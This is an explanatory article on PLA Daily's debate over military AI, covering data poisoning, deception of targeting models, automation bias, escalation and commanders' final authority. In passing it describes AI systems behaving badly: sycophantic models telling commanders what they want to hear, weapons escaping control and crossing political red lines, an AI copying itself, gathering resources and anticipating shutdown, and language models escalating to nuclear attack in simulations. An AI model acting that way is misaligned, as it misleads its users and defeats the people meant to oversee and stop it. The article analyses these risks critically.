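# PLA Daily on the risks of military AI and human control

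## PLA Daily and its debate on AI in war

PLA Daily (*Jiefangjun Bao*) is the official newspaper of China's Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body, chaired by Xi Jinping, that commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The commission's Political Work Department runs the paper, which was first published on 1 January 1956. Most of its readers are serving members of the PLA and the People's Armed Police, according to the translator's notes to Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), a PLA Daily article, though civilians have been able to get the paper since 1987. On many days the front page mirrors that of the party's own People's Daily, according to Lingua Sinica's *Spare Words Win Wars*. The inside pages are more varied and include articles by officers and military academics about future wars, with artificial intelligence (AI) now one of their main subjects.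 These writers expect a great deal from AI, but they also worry about faulty algorithms, weapons that escape control and wars that start or spread by mistake.

Much of this writing runs on a page titled Military Forum (军事论坛). Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, says that PLA Daily usually publishes four articles on military theory every Tuesday and Thursday. The Military Forum of Thursday 7 May 2020 is typical, and gives an e-mail address for submissions. In it, Xu and Yang (2020), in *管控好智能化风险* ("Managing the risks of intelligentization"), listed five dangers of military AI: an arms race, unreliable systems, shrinking human supervision, a lower threshold for war as cheap unmanned weapons multiply, and the spread of the technology to terrorists. On the same page, Li Jiyong argued that infantry must still be able to fight with the bayonet,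 Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang complained that war games had become less useful since they were computerized, and Liu Weiqi wrote about how to design a war in advance.

The page also has standing columns, including "Perspectives on Intelligentized Warfare" (智能化战争面面观), which had run to more than 70 instalments by April 2023. Rong and Hu's article appeared in this column and discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of mental work). Both men work at the PLA's National Defense University, which trains its most senior commanders, and Hu was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Authors with such posts are common. For *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) collected 52 articles published in Chinese media between October 2017 and December 2020, 69 percent of them from PLA Daily. Researchers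 at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's highest institute for military science, wrote over a quarter of the 52.

### What an article proves

Lim (2026) explains in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that nothing appears in PLA Daily without institutional authorization. An article therefore shows what the institution allows officers to say, but cannot show what they privately believe. Lim reads a message that the paper prints year after year as a commitment of the institution, whether or not anyone there is sincere about it. When a topic is missing, he infers that the institution does not permit it in print, though people there may still have noticed the problem.

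An article's publication also doesn't establish what PLA doctrine requires. Pollpeter and Kerrigan caution that the ideas in the 52 articles they reviewed may not represent official policy. They concluded in 2021 that the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding of AI warfare and would probably need one before it could develop doctrine.

*Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (The China Project, 2017) cites a rule from Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, that the higher an issuer ranks in the official hierarchy, the more authority its comments carry. An editorial in PLA Daily carries the authority of the whole newspaper and of the Central Military Commission, which sponsors it. A "commentator article" ranks just below an editorial. A theory article signed by one or two scholars or officers ranks lower still, because no committee has endorsed its wording. The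 political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that such lower-ranking pieces are still a useful guide to "the bounds of acceptable policy debate".

A defence ministry statement, by contrast, gives the position of the Chinese state, often with foreigners in mind. On 11 March 2026 the ministry's spokesperson, Jiang Bin, said that human primacy must hold in military AI and that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. According to China Daily (2026), he was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and that US forces had used AI tools extensively against Venezuela and Iran. The statement was therefore also a criticism of the United States. The Chinese text in Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* ("Military AI must stay under human direction and not run out of control") contains the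 principle of human primacy but lacks the clause about weapon systems, which is in the English version.

Foreign coverage can blur these differences. A piece in PLA Daily warned of AI sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they already believe or want to hear. The South China Morning Post headlined its report *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026), while the line beneath attributed the warning to a "PLA mouthpiece". A reader who sees only the headline could mistake a newspaper article for a decision by the high command.

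Editors also authorize articles that disagree with each other. Most of the writers whom Pollpeter and Kerrigan read expect people to stay in command of machines, while a minority expect machines to replace people completely. A single signed article therefore shows that its argument is permissible, but not much more. Repetition is better evidence of official thinking. *Deciphering PLA Media Commentaries on North Korea* similarly concludes that isolated articles often lack authority, while long-term trends in what PLA commentators write can reflect shifts in official thinking. Lim reads repeated messages as commitments, which seems right for a claim made in hundreds of articles but too strong for one made in two or three.

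### Intelligentized warfare

PLA theorists divide the history of war by its leading technology. A June 2019 Military Forum essay in PLA Daily (2019) lists wars of cold weapons, firearms, machines and information, and places recent conflicts in a late stage of information war with increasingly "intelligent" features. Pollpeter and Kerrigan describe the shift from mechanized to informatized to intelligentized warfare. In mechanized warfare, machines replaced human strength, and the range and mobility of platforms and the destructive power of ammunition mattered most. Informatized warfare, from the 1990s, emphasized networking those platforms and gathering information while denying it to the enemy. In intelligentized warfare, the next stage, AI is used throughout sensing, planning, weapons and command, and takes over work that people used to do. Its foundations, in the usual Chinese account,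 are data, algorithms and computing power.

Beyond that, the definition of AI is loose, and most of the 52 articles don't give one. One that does, from China Defense News, describes AI as serving to "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence". Enhancing a commander is very different from replacing one, and much of the argument over human control is about how far the PLA should move from the first toward the second.

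The pressure to replace human decision-makers comes from the speed of combat. Military writers break combat into a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, the "OODA loop". According to the lead essay on the Military Forum page of 18 May 2021, in PLA Daily (2021), the cycle shrank from about three days in the 1991 Gulf War to about three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. By the 2020 fighting in Nagorno-Karabakh, the author writes, drones found and struck targets almost at once. This last example is not quite comparable with the first, since a drone that attacks what it sees skips most of the work of a headquarters. The author concludes that decisions based only on a commander's experience now look slow and dull.

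Xi Jinping has made intelligentization a goal for the armed forces. In his report to the 19th Party Congress in October 2017, he called on the PLA to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". In its defence white paper of July 2019, the government recognized the first signs of intelligentized war, which a commentary from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) singles out as especially notable. At the 20th Congress in October 2022, Xi used the word three times, by Takagi's count, and promised to make the PLA a world-class military more quickly. On 30 July 2026, he told a Politburo study session that the PLA should make more military use of unmanned intelligent technologies and "gradually build an intelligent military system", according to Varma's *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (2026).

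PLA Daily therefore discusses the dangers of a programme that the military's commander-in-chief has ordered. It can debate how to carry out the programme, but hardly whether to. In October 2026, People's Daily's website reposted PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), a theory article on the timing and direction of military intelligentization. The article opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that once armies use a technical advance, it changes the way they fight almost by force, and often against their commanders' will.

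### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much control a person has over a machine. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each action. For example, a drone sends its operator a picture of a vehicle and cannot fire until the operator agrees. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself but a person can watch and stop it, as when a swarm of drones picks its own targets inside a set area while a commander watches and can call off the attack. *Out of the loop* means that people have no part once the mission starts. An unmanned submarine might wait on the seabed near a strait, with no radio link, and attack whatever its sensors classify as an enemy warship. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, cites a Chinese government working paper that uses much the same test for full autonomy: no human intervention or control "during the entire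 mission process".

PLA authors do not always keep to these meanings. In a Military Forum essay published on 11 February 2020 (PLA Daily, 2020), the author calls informatized war "human in the loop" and intelligentized war "data in the loop". Here the phrase refers to whether human judgement or data flows drive the fighting, not to who must approve a strike. The author also wants machines to take over from people in leading the processing of reconnaissance data, with people in support.

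The term "human control" is even less precise. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, found that PLA writers expected "human-machine collaborative decision making" to become the norm, with AI and officers complementing each other, but this could describe almost any division of labour. Two of the writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample would have people deploy the weapons, handle targeting, assign the missions and define success, after which the weapons would scout, strike and assess the damage by themselves. People are in command under this scheme, but they are out of the loop for the whole attack unless someone can still recall the weapons.

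Requiring approval for each strike may not ensure human control either. Writing about American forces in *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that by the time an AI system's overseer can approve or veto a particular strike, it is far too late in the process for that decision to amount to control.

### Takagi's survey of 2023

The best overview of the debate is by Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, published in the American journal Joint Force Quarterly in January 2025. He went through every article on military theory in PLA Daily in 2023, about 370 in all, to find out whether the PLA was overestimating AI or pursuing it despite knowing its weaknesses. Of these, 132, a little over a third, referred to intelligentization or the military use of AI. The rest included an essay on the strategy and tactics of "people's war" on the Military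 Forum page of 30 March 2023 (PLA Daily, 2023), in which the author restated the old Maoist principle that people, not things, decide who wins.

Takagi counted the articles that saw a use for AI in four areas.

| Use | Articles | What the authors expect from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Military decision-making | 40 | Faster decisions, forecasts of how a plan will turn out, draft plans |
| Unmanned weapons | 27 | Long missions in deep water or at high altitude, surprise attacks, swarms |
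| Cognitive operations | 14 | Close targeting of opinion and morale, disinformation |
| Situational awareness | 10 | One picture of the battlefield from satellites, drones, radar and the internet |

The four figures add up to 91, so at least 41 of the 132 articles fall outside them. Some of those concern training, logistics or weapons development. Decision-making is by far the most discussed use, and it is also the one closest to the commander's own job. These authors differ on how large a role AI should have in it. Some hold that current AI can only help to draft, simulate and improve plans. Others expect its role to grow in phases until it dominates battlefield decisions.

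Takagi also lists the dangers that the authors name:

- Unmanned weapons may slip out of control and act against their operators' intentions.
- Bias in the training data, accidental or deliberate, may make an AI system malfunction. An enemy can also corrupt the data on purpose, which is known as data poisoning.
- Unmanned weapons raise the risk of an unintended first strike.
- Military operations may outrun the political leaders who have to decide about them, so that a crisis escalates without anyone having chosen it.
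- Violent conflict may become more frequent, and may breach the ethics and the laws of war. AI has no empathy and does not understand those laws, and some authors fear that it could kill innocent people indiscriminately. They want a human in the loop for that reason.

Takagi concluded that the PLA is "deeply aware" of AI's dangers and limits, and he found its list of them much like the one in American writing. The list is solid evidence that Chinese officers can discuss these dangers in their official newspaper, but weaker evidence of how much weight they give them. Takagi counted uses of AI but not dangers, for which he offers only "many", "some" and occasionally "one article". He does not explain how he sorted the articles or mention a second reader who might have sorted them differently. He also writes about what "the PLA" thinks, although his material is theory articles whose authors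 contradict one another.

Takagi already had a view when he began the survey. His earlier essay, *New Tech, New Concepts*, compares the PLA's plans for AI with the German breakthrough in the Ardennes in 1940, and the survey ends with the same comparison. He also makes at least one factual error. He writes that the 19th Congress in 2017 did not mention intelligentization, but Xi's report to it contains the call that Pollpeter and Kerrigan quote.

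The choice of year also matters because 2023 was the first full year after both the 20th Congress and the release of ChatGPT, and much of what Takagi summarizes is about ChatGPT and what it could not do. According to Rong and Hu's translator, PLA writing on AI has since moved towards practical matters such as procurement and the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. There is also more of it now. In a keyword search, Lim found 967 PLA Daily articles from 2018 that mention AI or unmanned systems, and 2,513 from 2025.

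Most of the listed concerns also appear in older articles. In 2020, Xu and Yang warned of poisoned data, declining human supervision and pre-emptive attack. Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample, which ends that year, includes two concerns missing from Takagi's summary. One is that people who kill through a screen grow numb to killing. The other is that so many people are involved in making and using an autonomous weapon that it may be impossible to tell who is responsible for what it does.

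## Machine error and the commander's final decision

PLA Daily describes three ways in which AI can lead to a bad order: the system is wrong, an enemy deceives it, or a commander believes it too readily. Its remedy for all three is that the commander keeps the right to make the final decision and is responsible for the result. This only works if the commander can tell when the machine has erred, which may be getting harder. PLA Daily wrote on 5 November 2026 that wider sensing and faster computing have made the battlefield more transparent, but that uncertainty persists in every link of the chain of command and is better hidden.

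### Bad data and unfamiliar conditions

A machine-learning system derives its rules from examples, so it makes mistakes when the examples don't resemble the battlefield. Lim found some 340 PLA Daily articles that link AI to training data, sampling or data quality, including nine from 2018 and 77 from 2025. In one, the author warns that a model may direct fire at secondary targets because its training data was skewed. For example, most of the important targets in the training images might be radar stations, because those are easy to photograph. The system would then learn to associate importance with antennas. In battle it would rank a weather station above the plain van that holds the enemy's headquarters, and produce a fire plan that assigns the missiles to the weather station.

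Lim also found warnings about systems with "high score, low ability". A model trained on a narrow set of examples does well when tested on similar ones, but fails on a coast or against an enemy that the examples didn't cover. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own, and false reporting by its units may spoil some of its peacetime data. According to *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Chinese experts worry about how the PLA gathers and manages military data and about its weak testing and evaluation. *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the American research institute NBR, also lists unreliable systems and a lack of trustworthy data among the obstacles to using AI in command.

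A commander who receives a bad target list may be unable to see what is wrong with it. Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu explain why in the lead essay of PLA Daily's Military Forum page of 18 May 2021. They write that machine learning does not follow rules written by a programmer, so nobody can fully explain its results or predict its blind spots. Such a system is a black box because people cannot trace its outputs to reasons they can check. They conclude that the risk grows with the machine's autonomy. Xu and Yang wrote in 2020 that AI systems make each other more fragile when many operate on one battlefield.

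### Deception

An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan, writing in PLA Daily in December 2026, name deepfakes, polluted data and tricks against algorithms, and say that these have thickened the fog of war. An enemy could pollute the data by slipping mislabelled pictures into a training set, so that the system learns to identify a certain missile launcher as a lorry. A deepfake or decoy leaves the system intact but gives it false information. In either case, the commander receives a clear but false picture of the battlefield and may send troops against an empty position or past an occupied one.

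On the same PLA Daily page of May 2021, Lu Feng and Liu Zhichao advise units to protect themselves by deceiving the enemy with false targets, feints and camouflage. They cite Kosovo, where by their account the Yugoslav army hid its equipment in wooded mountains and kept more than 80 percent of its strength through 78 days of NATO bombing. NATO relied mostly on human analysts in 1999, so people can be fooled too. But one analyst may see what another has missed, whereas copies of one model will all misread the same decoy. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this problem "algorithmic monoculture". They argue that an organization whose members all rely on shared models loses the variety of minds that would catch what the models cannot.

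Sun and Li want commanders to compare sources and to use cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar data and so helps expose reports that don't fit. Comparing sources is sound advice as long as they are independent. If the drone feed, the satellite picture and the written summary have all passed through the same poisoned model, they will agree, and the commander will become more confident in the error. Cluster analysis is also an algorithm that an enemy can try to deceive.

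### Too much trust, and AI sycophancy

Even a system that is usually right can do harm if commanders stop questioning it. Sun and Li write that a constantly updated picture of the battlefield gives commanders the feeling of a "God's-eye view", while software quickly produces plans that look almost perfect. Some commanders, they write, come to depend on these outputs without noticing, until they hand over even the final decision on matters of life and death. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. A bad order can then result from an ordinary machine error that a person could have caught but did not look for.

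AI sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, makes the problem worse. *Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) treats it as an emerging risk of the software that armies use to help with targeting and planning. Liu reports that a June 2026 PLA Daily article on the subject attributes sycophancy to the way developers train models, particularly their use of human feedback. Developers commonly ask people to rate or compare a model's answers, then adjust the model to give more answers like those rated highly. People tend to like being agreed with, so an answer that goes along with a user's mistake can earn a better rating than one that corrects it. Over many rounds of training, the model learns to agree.

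The article applies this to intelligence assessment, command and wargames. Suppose a commander is convinced that the enemy will land in the north and asks an AI assistant to assess the evidence. A sycophantic model emphasizes the ships gathering in the north and dismisses those in the south as a feint. Its assessment largely repeats the commander's own opinion, but the commander takes it for independent confirmation and moves the reserves north. The article calls the result an "information cocoon". A staff officer who still suspects a landing in the south now has to dispute the AI's assessment as well as the commander's view.

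In a wargame, a sycophantic model can simulate an enemy that defends where the plan expects and collapses when the plan expects. Li Wei and Liang Xiaoping, also on the PLA Daily page of May 2021, had wanted AI to strengthen the "blue force", the side that plays the enemy in PLA exercises. They advised planners to assume a strong enemy and judge their own side strictly. If the model flatters the planner instead, a weak plan does well in the wargame and is then used in war. The June 2026 author expects more tactical and strategic miscalculations, heavier losses and more collateral damage.

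Sycophancy is a particular problem for anyone who relies on the commander's final decision to catch machine errors, because the error comes from the commander's own opinion. A senior officer with firm views may be at greater risk than a hesitant one, since firm views give the model more to agree with. According to the Asser Institute's notice of *Digital Yes-Men*, Kwik proposes designing the systems better and training the people who use them.

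### What final authority requires

The commander's final authority is one of PLA Daily's most regular themes. Lim counted 45 articles that explicitly asserted it in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Most of this increase comes from the growth in writing about AI. As a share of all articles that mention AI or unmanned systems, these articles rose from about 5 percent to about 6 percent. Lim also counted set phrases, such as "the commander decides", which can appear in articles that don't explain how the commander would decide.

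In an article of 31 December 2024, quoted in The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, the author prefers a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", with commanders devising the strategy and tactics and the technology carrying them out. Machines also analyse data and suggest actions, but the commander makes the final decision as a safeguard against black-box errors. This safeguard lets a person reject a bad suggestion before it has consequences, but it doesn't cover errors AI makes while executing a plan, which happen after the commander has decided. The author also complains that AI works within predefined limits and lacks originality, whereas Li, Zhang and Cao had complained that nobody can predict it. One system can have both faults, but they call for different kinds of supervision.

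Sun and Li give the most practical account. Their PLA Daily article contains four warnings, each of which pairs a benefit of AI with a temptation:

- **Reconnaissance.** AI can watch the whole battlefield, but commanders should not believe that the fog has lifted.
- **Planning.** AI can write plans, but commanders should not simply obey the computation. Machines are good at "doing things right", while "doing the right thing" still depends on people. The human must be the last and most important "gate".
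- **Control.** Networks let a commander direct the most distant unit in person, but a commander who does so loses sight of the whole battle and usurps the work of subordinates.
- **Delegation.** Units that can find and strike targets by themselves need less direction, but with too much freedom they may scatter the force's efforts, break the rules of engagement in pursuit of destruction, or even cross political red lines.

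Sun and Li recognize that the warnings about control and delegation conflict. They settle on "moderate intervention", in which the commander watches the main actions, the key moments and the thresholds for action, and leaves the rest alone. The human "gate" therefore does not apply to every shot. This is a more realistic approach to command than promising that a person will approve everything, but it depends on choosing the key moments correctly in advance.

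Sun and Li also give a rule for emergencies. If a system's instructions logically conflict with the operational design (the commander's overall concept of the operation) during a mission, people must step in at once and take back the authority to decide. The rule works if, for example, the design keeps a bridge intact for a later advance and the system orders a strike on it. But it gives no reason to intervene when a mistaken order fits the design, as when the design calls for destroying a supply convoy and the system mistakes a column of refugees' lorries for that convoy. A sycophantic system's errors would be even harder to catch, since it tends to produce whatever fits the commander's plan. The rule can also lead a commander to overrule a better decision. If the enemy has already mined the bridge and the system has detected this, its order to strike conflicts with the design because the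 design is out of date.

### The argument from responsibility

PLA Daily gives two reasons, often in the same sentence, why a person should have the last word even though the machine may sometimes be right. An article of 3 December 2026, for example, grants that algorithms are better at fast calculation, pattern recognition and handling large amounts of information, but says that people understand complex situations, judge values and bear the ultimate responsibility.

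Responsibility provides one argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone must answer for decisions in war.
2. A machine cannot answer for anything.
3. Whoever answers for a decision must be the one who makes it.
4. Therefore a person must make the decision.

The other argument is that people should make the decisions in war because they judge better than machines. War demands creativity, a grasp of context and a sense of what is worth doing, all of which machines lack.

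Better AI would threaten the argument from ability first. The claim that machines lack judgement is about particular machines, and the December 2024 article's remarks on originality are already dated. Some of the writers Takagi read expect AI's role in decisions to grow in phases, so for them the claim is temporary. Once machines judge better than commanders, the principle that the best judge should decide becomes a reason to let machines decide. This could also happen because commanders' judgement gets worse. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that a commander's intuition develops through practice and that reliance on AI erodes it. Officers who have spent their careers approving AI recommendations may have little independent judgement left.

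The argument from responsibility does not depend on how well the machine performs, since even a flawless machine could not stand before a court martial. Its weak point is the premise that whoever answers for a decision must have made it. Armies already hold commanders responsible for much that they did not personally decide, including what their subordinates do under their orders. By the same logic, a commander who chose to deploy a machine could answer for its decisions. The argument therefore shows that some person must be answerable, but not that a person must approve each strike. That conclusion requires the further claim that it is unfair to blame someone for an outcome they had no real chance to prevent. The claim is plausible, and satisfying it would require the PLA to give commanders a real chance to stop a strike, not just have them sign the order.

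Both arguments draw on the old principle that people, not things, decide who wins, which Mao Zedong set out in *On Protracted War* (1938). PLA Daily writers have applied this to AI, and Lim cites a 2018 article whose author calls the human the "leading factor" in war however far AI advances. On the PLA Daily page of May 2021, Liu Yuanyuan draws on Mao's advice about reconnaissance: collect as much material as possible, then discard the dross, remove the false and reason from the surface of things to what lies beneath. Liu would let software help process the information but wants the commander to do the reasoning, which is good advice against decoys and deepfakes.

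Yet Mao was explaining how a poorly armed side could win through morale, mobilization and strategy, not who should authorize an attack. His principle that people decide wars is compatible even with weapons that nobody supervises, so long as people designed them and chose the strategy. Li, Zhang and Cao come close to this view when they describe intelligent sensing, decision and strike as the ultimate contest of *human* intelligence. An article that repeats the slogan is therefore poor evidence that its author wants a person to approve each strike.

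### Seconds to decide

Li, Zhang and Cao write that the decision cycle shrank from three days in 1991 to ten minutes in 2003 and close to real time by 2020. That speed is the hardest test of the commander's final authority, because it gives commanders a reason to depend on machines they also have reason to distrust, given the black boxes that Li, Zhang and Cao warn of.

Three days are enough to send a second reconnaissance flight, question a source and argue with the staff. Ten minutes might allow another look at the picture and a call to one unit, but in practice they allow less, because they must also cover finding the target, passing the order and firing. If a system proposes 120 targets in an hour and one officer has to approve them, the officer has 30 seconds for each. That is enough to check that the target is inside the permitted area, that its type is on the approved list and that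 the map shows no friendly troops nearby, all of which software could also check. It is not enough to find out whether the image is fake, whether the model's training covered this kind of terrain, or whether a family has moved into the building since the last flight. With five seconds for each target, the officer can only read a label and press a button.

Other pressures further reduce the useful time. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, writes that stress, uncertainty and organizational pressure make decisions less reliable when time is short. Li, Zhang and Cao expect commanders to face incomplete intelligence and unclear rules of engagement, which may put even the approved list in doubt.

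Approval has become a formality when an officer would approve a wrong recommendation as readily as a right one. An army can measure this by putting false targets into an exercise and counting how many the officers reject, first with 30 seconds per target and then with five. If the rejections disappear as the pace rises, their approval adds delay but no judgement. The weakness in testing and evaluation that worries CSET's experts matters here too, because without such tests the PLA would not know at what speed its human "gate" stops working.

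The December 2024 article cites missile defence as a reassuring example because, according to The Star, even advanced autonomous systems in that field typically leave the final decision to a human operator. This is a poor example, since missile defence is the field in which waiting for a person is most often fatal. The American Phalanx, a gun that protects ships against incoming missiles, has a mode in which it detects, tracks and fires without an operator's approval. The human decision comes earlier, when someone switches that mode on.

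Many decisions in war are much slower than this. Deciding whether to open an offensive, where to send the reserves and which kinds of target to allow takes hours or days, so a commander's approval can be real. Commanders also have time at this pace to set the thresholds that Sun and Li recommend. Sun and Li's emergency rule is harder to apply, because someone has to notice that the machine's instructions conflict with the operational design before anyone can take back control. When the machine acts within seconds, perhaps only another algorithm can raise the alarm in time.

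## Autonomous weapons, escalation and the ethics of killing

When fighting moves too fast for an officer to check each target, armies have a reason to let weapons choose targets themselves. PLA Daily warns that such weapons could escape control (失控), start unintended wars and kill people whom the law protects.

### What losing control means

Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, says Chinese writers on AI have used the term "loss of control" without defining it. He proposes a definition in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), under which people lose control when an AI system does not work toward the goals they intended, or when they cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. Either can happen without the other. A drone that veers off course is not doing what its operator intended, but the operator may still be able to shut it down. A missile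 that circles an area with no radio link may do exactly what its makers wanted, but nobody can stop it if it malfunctions.

In PLA Daily the term covers several problems. A weapon may malfunction, as when a damaged sensor leads a drone to attack its own side's lorries. Better testing and an off switch would help. A weapon may also work perfectly but go too far. For example, a drone with orders to destroy a tank company might follow the last tanks over a border that political leaders had put off limits. An off switch would stop it only if someone noticed in time. Sun and Li warned of this kind of failure in December 2026, writing that units left to act alone may cross political red lines.

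An AI might also become too capable for people to supervise, and an off switch offers little protection if the system can predict when people will use it. Li Qiang quotes a Chinese governance framework that describes an AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself and competing with people for power.

### Faster war and cheaper war

Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei's article in PLA Daily of 7 May 2020 gives a short but unusually explicit account of how AI could start a war. Xu and Yang first warn of an arms race, then point out that good engineering cannot guarantee reliability, because in war it is normal for an enemy to break into a system and sabotage it. A self-driving car has to cope with rain and potholes, but not with an enemy trying to make it crash.

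On autonomy, they expect human supervision to weaken or even disappear, in strategic decisions as well as tactical ones. They imagine a fully automated battlefield on which AI systems lock on to targets, from missile silos to aircraft carriers, as soon as war breaks out, and then devise fast and precise ways to strike them. Their first argument about escalation follows from this picture:

1. AI shortens the time one side needs to find targets and decide how to strike them.
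2. Its opponent therefore has less time to react and decide.
3. A side that waits may lose the initiative before it has done anything.
4. Each side is therefore more tempted to strike first, which endangers strategic stability.

They add that if machines also make the strategic decisions, a misjudgement could be devastating.

The third step is the weak one. Having little time is a reason to hurry only if waiting could lead to greater losses, and that depends on what a first strike can achieve. Suppose a state expects to lose 100 units if its enemy strikes first, 60 if it strikes first itself, and nothing if neither side strikes. If it puts the chance of an enemy attack at *p*, its expected loss is 100*p* if it waits and 60 if it strikes, so striking first makes sense only when *p* is above 0.6. Now suppose AI helps it destroy more of the enemy's missiles on the ground, so that it loses only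 30 by striking first. Striking first then makes sense at any *p* above 0.3. But if the enemy has submarines that would survive and retaliate in full, the state loses 100 even if it strikes first, so striking first never reduces its expected loss, however short the time.

So the argument holds only if AI makes a first strike better at preventing retaliation and leaders already think an attack fairly likely. Many Chinese analysts seem to accept the first condition. Jingdong Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026) reports their fear that American surveillance using AI could locate China's launchers on land and at sea, that precise conventional or nuclear weapons could then destroy them, and that improved missile defences could intercept missiles launched in retaliation. This may exaggerate what AI can do, since an attacker who destroys nine launchers out of ten still faces retaliation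 from the tenth. The same sensors could also warn of an attack earlier, giving the defender back some time.

Xu and Yang's second route to war starts with what they call diversification. Unmanned weapons are multiplying, they write, and in a society where everyday devices are online, even civilian equipment could become a weapon. Swarms are relatively cheap, and an army that fights with machines loses fewer people. This changes the balance of gains and losses and greatly lowers the threshold for war. It is also hard to tell attack from defence, or scouting from attack, when algorithms control underwater vehicles, aircraft, craft in near space and software. An opponent may mistake a scouting mission for a direct attack.

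This argument assumes that governments hold back from using force because they fear casualties on their own side. They often do, but they also fear retaliation, which can kill people even if the first attack involved only machines. The argument also assumes that states will respond to an incident with a drone much as they would to one with a crewed aircraft, and they may not. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Cheap machines may therefore lead to more clashes while making each one less likely to escalate.

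The danger of misreading is more convincing. A navy that detects an unmanned submarine near its base cannot hail a crew and ask what it is doing, and the same hull can carry a camera or an explosive charge. Such an incident could also push a state's estimate of the chance of attack past its threshold for striking, which the first argument does not explain. In the example above, a state with a threshold of 0.3 has no reason to strike while it puts the chance of attack at 0.05. If it finds an unidentified craft beside its missile submarines during a crisis, its estimate might jump to 0.4.

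Xu and Yang also explain why keeping the technology out of dangerous hands will be difficult. AI is more software than hardware, and civilian companies keep improving it, so it is much harder to track than other technologies that matter to national security. They compare the spread of AI weapons over global networks to radioactive material scattered around the world. This understates the problem in one respect, because software is easy to copy, unlike radioactive material. But a terrorist group with a copy of a targeting program would still have to obtain drones and explosives.

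PLA Daily returned to this concern in July 2021 with an article, listed in Yuan's notes, whose title calls AI a key variable for global strategic stability.

### AGI and the authority to fire

Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, from January 2025, goes much further. Rong and Hu write that many people regard AI as an "enabling" technology that improves existing weapons, and expect it to disappoint as cyberweapons did. They think AGI is different because it would react faster and know more than any person, and above all because it would speed up science.

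Rong and Hu then ask whether AGI might make war disappear. The idea comes from the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who argued that wars result from mistaken assessments of each side's strength or will. If AGI assesses these better, there should be fewer wars. Rong and Hu accept that it would reduce miscalculation, but they doubt the conclusion. Some wars have other causes, and AGI would add its own uncertainties, which they call an "artificial intelligence fog", because it is opaque and nobody has used it in war.

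They also worry that leaders with better intelligence will become overconfident and gamble. More accurate assessments can produce more disasters if leaders act on them more often. Suppose a general staff is wrong in 20 percent of its assessments and its cautious government acts on 10 out of every 100, which leads to two mistaken actions. A government with an AGI that is wrong only 5 percent of the time would make two or three if it trusted the AGI enough to act on 50 out of 100.

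In their own escalation argument, Rong and Hu expect AGI to make autonomous weapons so fast, and so strong in swarms, that attacking becomes easy and defending hard. Striking first then becomes the best defence, they argue, and this creates new security dilemmas, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind. This gives a reason for striking first that Xu and Yang left out, but Rong and Hu assert the offensive advantage without showing it. Defenders can use AGI and swarms too. In Ukraine, cheap drones have inflicted heavy losses on either army when it tries to advance, which mostly helps the side that is holding ground. The argument also works only if the advantage is large enough to prevent serious retaliation, for the same reason as before.

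A related worry is that lagging states will send immature AGI weapons into battle. Rong and Hu note that drone use in recent limited wars has already led many small and medium-sized countries to buy drones in large numbers.

#### A dilemma about deterrence

Rong and Hu also ask whether AGI could become the "ultimate deterrent", as nuclear weapons are. They see a dilemma in whether to give AGI the authority to fire. Withholding it would weaken much of the deterrent effect, but granting it would let machines with no stake in human life decide who lives and who dies. They do not choose between the two options.

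The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks because it assumes that a threat deters only if the response comes at machine speed. Nuclear deterrence has rested largely on forces that can survive an attack, such as submarines at sea, so that people can order retaliation hours or days later. Speed matters more when a slow response would be useless, as when one swarm attacks another. Even then, a commander can authorize a weapon in advance to fire only at certain targets, within a set area and period. The weapon still selects whom to kill, but within limits that a person has set.

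As evidence of the danger, Rong and Hu cite research at "Cornell University" in which large models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks" even from a neutral posture. Their translator identifies this as *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere. Cornell only hosts the website where they posted it. In each simulation, copies of one language model ran eight imaginary countries and chose actions each turn, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, and some used nuclear weapons even in a scenario that began without a conflict. An army would be unlikely to choose the most erratic model, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

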